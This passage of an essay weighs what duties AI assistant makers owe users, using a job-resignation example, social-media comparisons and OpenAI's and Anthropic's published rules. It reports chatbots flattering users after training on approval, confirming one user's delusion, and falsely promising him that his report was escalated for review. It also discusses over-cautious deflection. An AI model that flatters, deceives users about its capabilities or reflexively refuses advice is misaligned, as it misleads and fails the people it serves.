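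The numbers are invented, and current assistants probably can't predict one person's decision this well, since picking the reply with the best predicted effect barely helped the commercial models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But Sharma and colleagues found that careers were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, in conversations where users handed decisions or actions over to Claude.

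| Policy | What she reads first | Chance that she resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as she would like | She deserves better than this job | 80% |
| Answer neutrally | A list of reasons on each side | 55% if reasons to leave come first, 45% if reasons to stay do |
| Disclose the likely influence | Advice to find another job first, and a warning that this may sway her | 20% if she ignores the warning, nearer 50% if she heeds it |
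| Ask before advising | A question about what she wants from the answer | Depends on her replies |

The first policy would probably get a thumbs-up. But the decision then depends on her mood on one evening, and if she regrets it, the company may never find out.

OpenAI's rules come close to the neutral policy. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to break up with someone. In the approved answer, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide, then asks when things started to change. In the job example, a balanced list reduces the effect of framing from 60 percentage points to 10, though one side still has to come first. The greater drawback is that the assistant withholds a judgement that may be good.

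Suppose 100 people ask an assistant the same question. Alone, 60 of them would decide well. The assistant's recommendation would be right for 75, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If everyone follows the recommendation, 30 people who would have decided badly will decide well, and 15 who would have decided well will decide badly. A neutral answer would avoid harming the 15 but wouldn't help the 30. Strong influence can therefore do more good than harm, but the company can't tell whether it does without finding out how people's decisions turned out.

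Disclosure gives her a recommendation and a reason to be wary of it. It may not work, because an adviser who admits to being persuasive can seem more trustworthy. The warning may also be untrue. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, which Adler describes as a false promise. A warning that a model makes up on the spot would be no more reliable, so a company would have to base it on tests. It could show the warning to a random half of a group of volunteers and check whether framing then affected them less than the other half, since a warning that made no difference would mostly protect the company.

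If an assistant asks first, the user can say whether she wants a recommendation or just help thinking. Sharma and colleagues class asking for consent as a response that doesn't take over a user's judgement. Questions still influence her, since a question about savings makes her think about savings. They also take time. If each question took 30 seconds, asking one in each of 100 million daily conversations would take more than 800,000 hours of users' time a day. Asking in one conversation out of a hundred would take about 8,000.

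For this user, asking first seems best. If she then wants a recommendation, the assistant should give a frank one and remind her that she regretted leaving her last job suddenly. If she had asked which kettle to buy, it should have just answered. The right policy depends on how hard the decision is to undo and how much the framing affects it. But to estimate the effect of framing, a company has to build a predictor of its own influence, and it could use the same predictor to choose the most persuasive answer, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

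### Whether the platform record is a fair guide

Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, thinks the history of social media should make regulators of chatbots wary. Platforms voluntarily gave outside researchers access and later withdrew it. In 2023 Twitter began charging academics up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for data, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram. He argues that chatbot makers are now asking for the same trust, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies' own assessments. He prefers the approach of European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples.

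This is a strong argument about access and self-assessment, but weaker evidence that assistants harm people as feeds may have done. An academic argues in CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026) that a significant amount of data links heavy use of chatbots to behaviour associated with addiction. As in the studies of social media, such a link doesn't show which causes which. The makers of assistants don't need Facebook's example to foresee flattery, however. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that rewarding users' approval had probably helped make ChatGPT flatter them, so any company that trains on approval now should expect the same.

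Adrian Chan, who wrote about the design of social media in 2012, argues in *Principles of Social Interaction Design, Revisited for AI* (2026) that AI "is not the next social medium" and isn't a channel between people. If he is right, several complaints about platforms don't apply to assistants. An assistant has no "like" counts, it doesn't give political parties a reason to write nastier posts, and nobody has to keep using it just because their friends do.

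An assistant also answers requests, whereas a feed supplies posts that nobody asked for. This difference does little to protect users from flattery. People who received sycophantic answers from ChatGPT in April 2025 had asked for answers, but not for sycophancy. The analogy with social media therefore works well for harms that come from training a system on what people approve of in the moment, but poorly for harms that depend on other users.

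A third position is that strict duties would make assistants uselessly cautious or require companies to spy on their users. OpenAI makes part of this case in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It doesn't want to train models to obey or refuse instructions based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality". It also points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. Its rules treat excessive caution as a failure too. If someone asks whether to buy a certain stock, the model violates those rules if it only says that it isn't a licensed adviser and lists some things to consider.

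OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding strict duties, but the worry that they would make assistants too cautious is sound. If a company were liable whenever someone regretted taking its assistant's advice, the safest response to the woman with the unhappy job would be to send her to a careers adviser. The worry about monitoring is weaker, at least for OpenAI, which already uses software to detect breaches of its usage policies. After human review, it may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Tracking each user's opinions for years would be far more intrusive, though.

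### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's rules forbid its models from pursuing revenue for the company. If a user is short of money, needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, and asks about upgrading, the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough. Another rule, "Respect real-world ties", forbids any relationship with a user that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who described the aim as avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Users and developers can't override this rule, so ChatGPT isn't supposed to replace a user's friends even if she asks it to.

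OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves open how the company would tell good use from bad, the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described for feeds. The rules also cover only the model. OpenAI treats memory as a separate part of the product, although in the job example memory lets the assistant predict what will sway her. A ban on models pursuing revenue also doesn't stop the company from selling advertisements.

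A revision in August 2026 added both guidance on how models should relate to teenagers and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). ChatGPT's false promise to Brooks was a failure to be clear about its capabilities and limits.

Companies can also publish how far their models fall short. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and has released tests that measure compliance section by section. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for example in its model reports. Outsiders can compare these commitments with what the models do. But each company still writes both the rules and the tests, which is Belli's complaint.

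### Which duties survive

The objections rule out some duties and narrow others.

| Possible duty | Does it survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure effects on users, including small groups | Yes | Experiments on volunteers don't require monitoring everyone |
| Disclose the findings and let outsiders check them | Yes | Only the company can see the conversations |
| Not reward a model for influence users didn't ask for | Yes | It restricts training and leaves the model free to give advice |
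| Respond when existing software flags a user in danger | Yes, in a narrow form | The company already has the information |
| Ask before advising on major decisions | Only as a default that users can turn off | Some people just want an answer |
| Warn about influence in every answer | No | Users would soon ignore the warnings |
| Stay neutral, or have no influence | No | It is impossible, and trying would withhold good advice |
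| Track every user's opinions over time | No | The intrusion would probably outweigh the benefit |

Measuring how assistants change their users would not be very burdensome. A company would need roughly 9,000 volunteers, in two equal groups, to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is about what people gained by leaving Facebook. Detecting an average effect of 0.02, which could mean serious harm to 2 per cent of users, would take nearly 80,000 volunteers, or about one in 10,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. The volunteers could also agree to let researchers follow them across conversations, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do for privacy reasons.

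The duty not to reward influence needs an exception for people who want to change. Someone who asks for help to quit smoking wants a persuasive assistant, and a maths tutor that didn't change what its pupils understood would be useless. The duty should cover training that rewards a model for changing users' opinions or tastes, or for making them depend on it, when they haven't asked for that. It should also cover training on approval ratings, unless the company uses another signal to penalise flattery and tests that the penalty works. Outsiders can't tell any of this from the model's answers alone, so an auditor would need to see what the company rewards in training.

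The duty to respond to a flag should usually mean changing what the assistant does next. In a case like Brooks's, the assistant could stop confirming his delusion and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts, without any employee reading the conversation.
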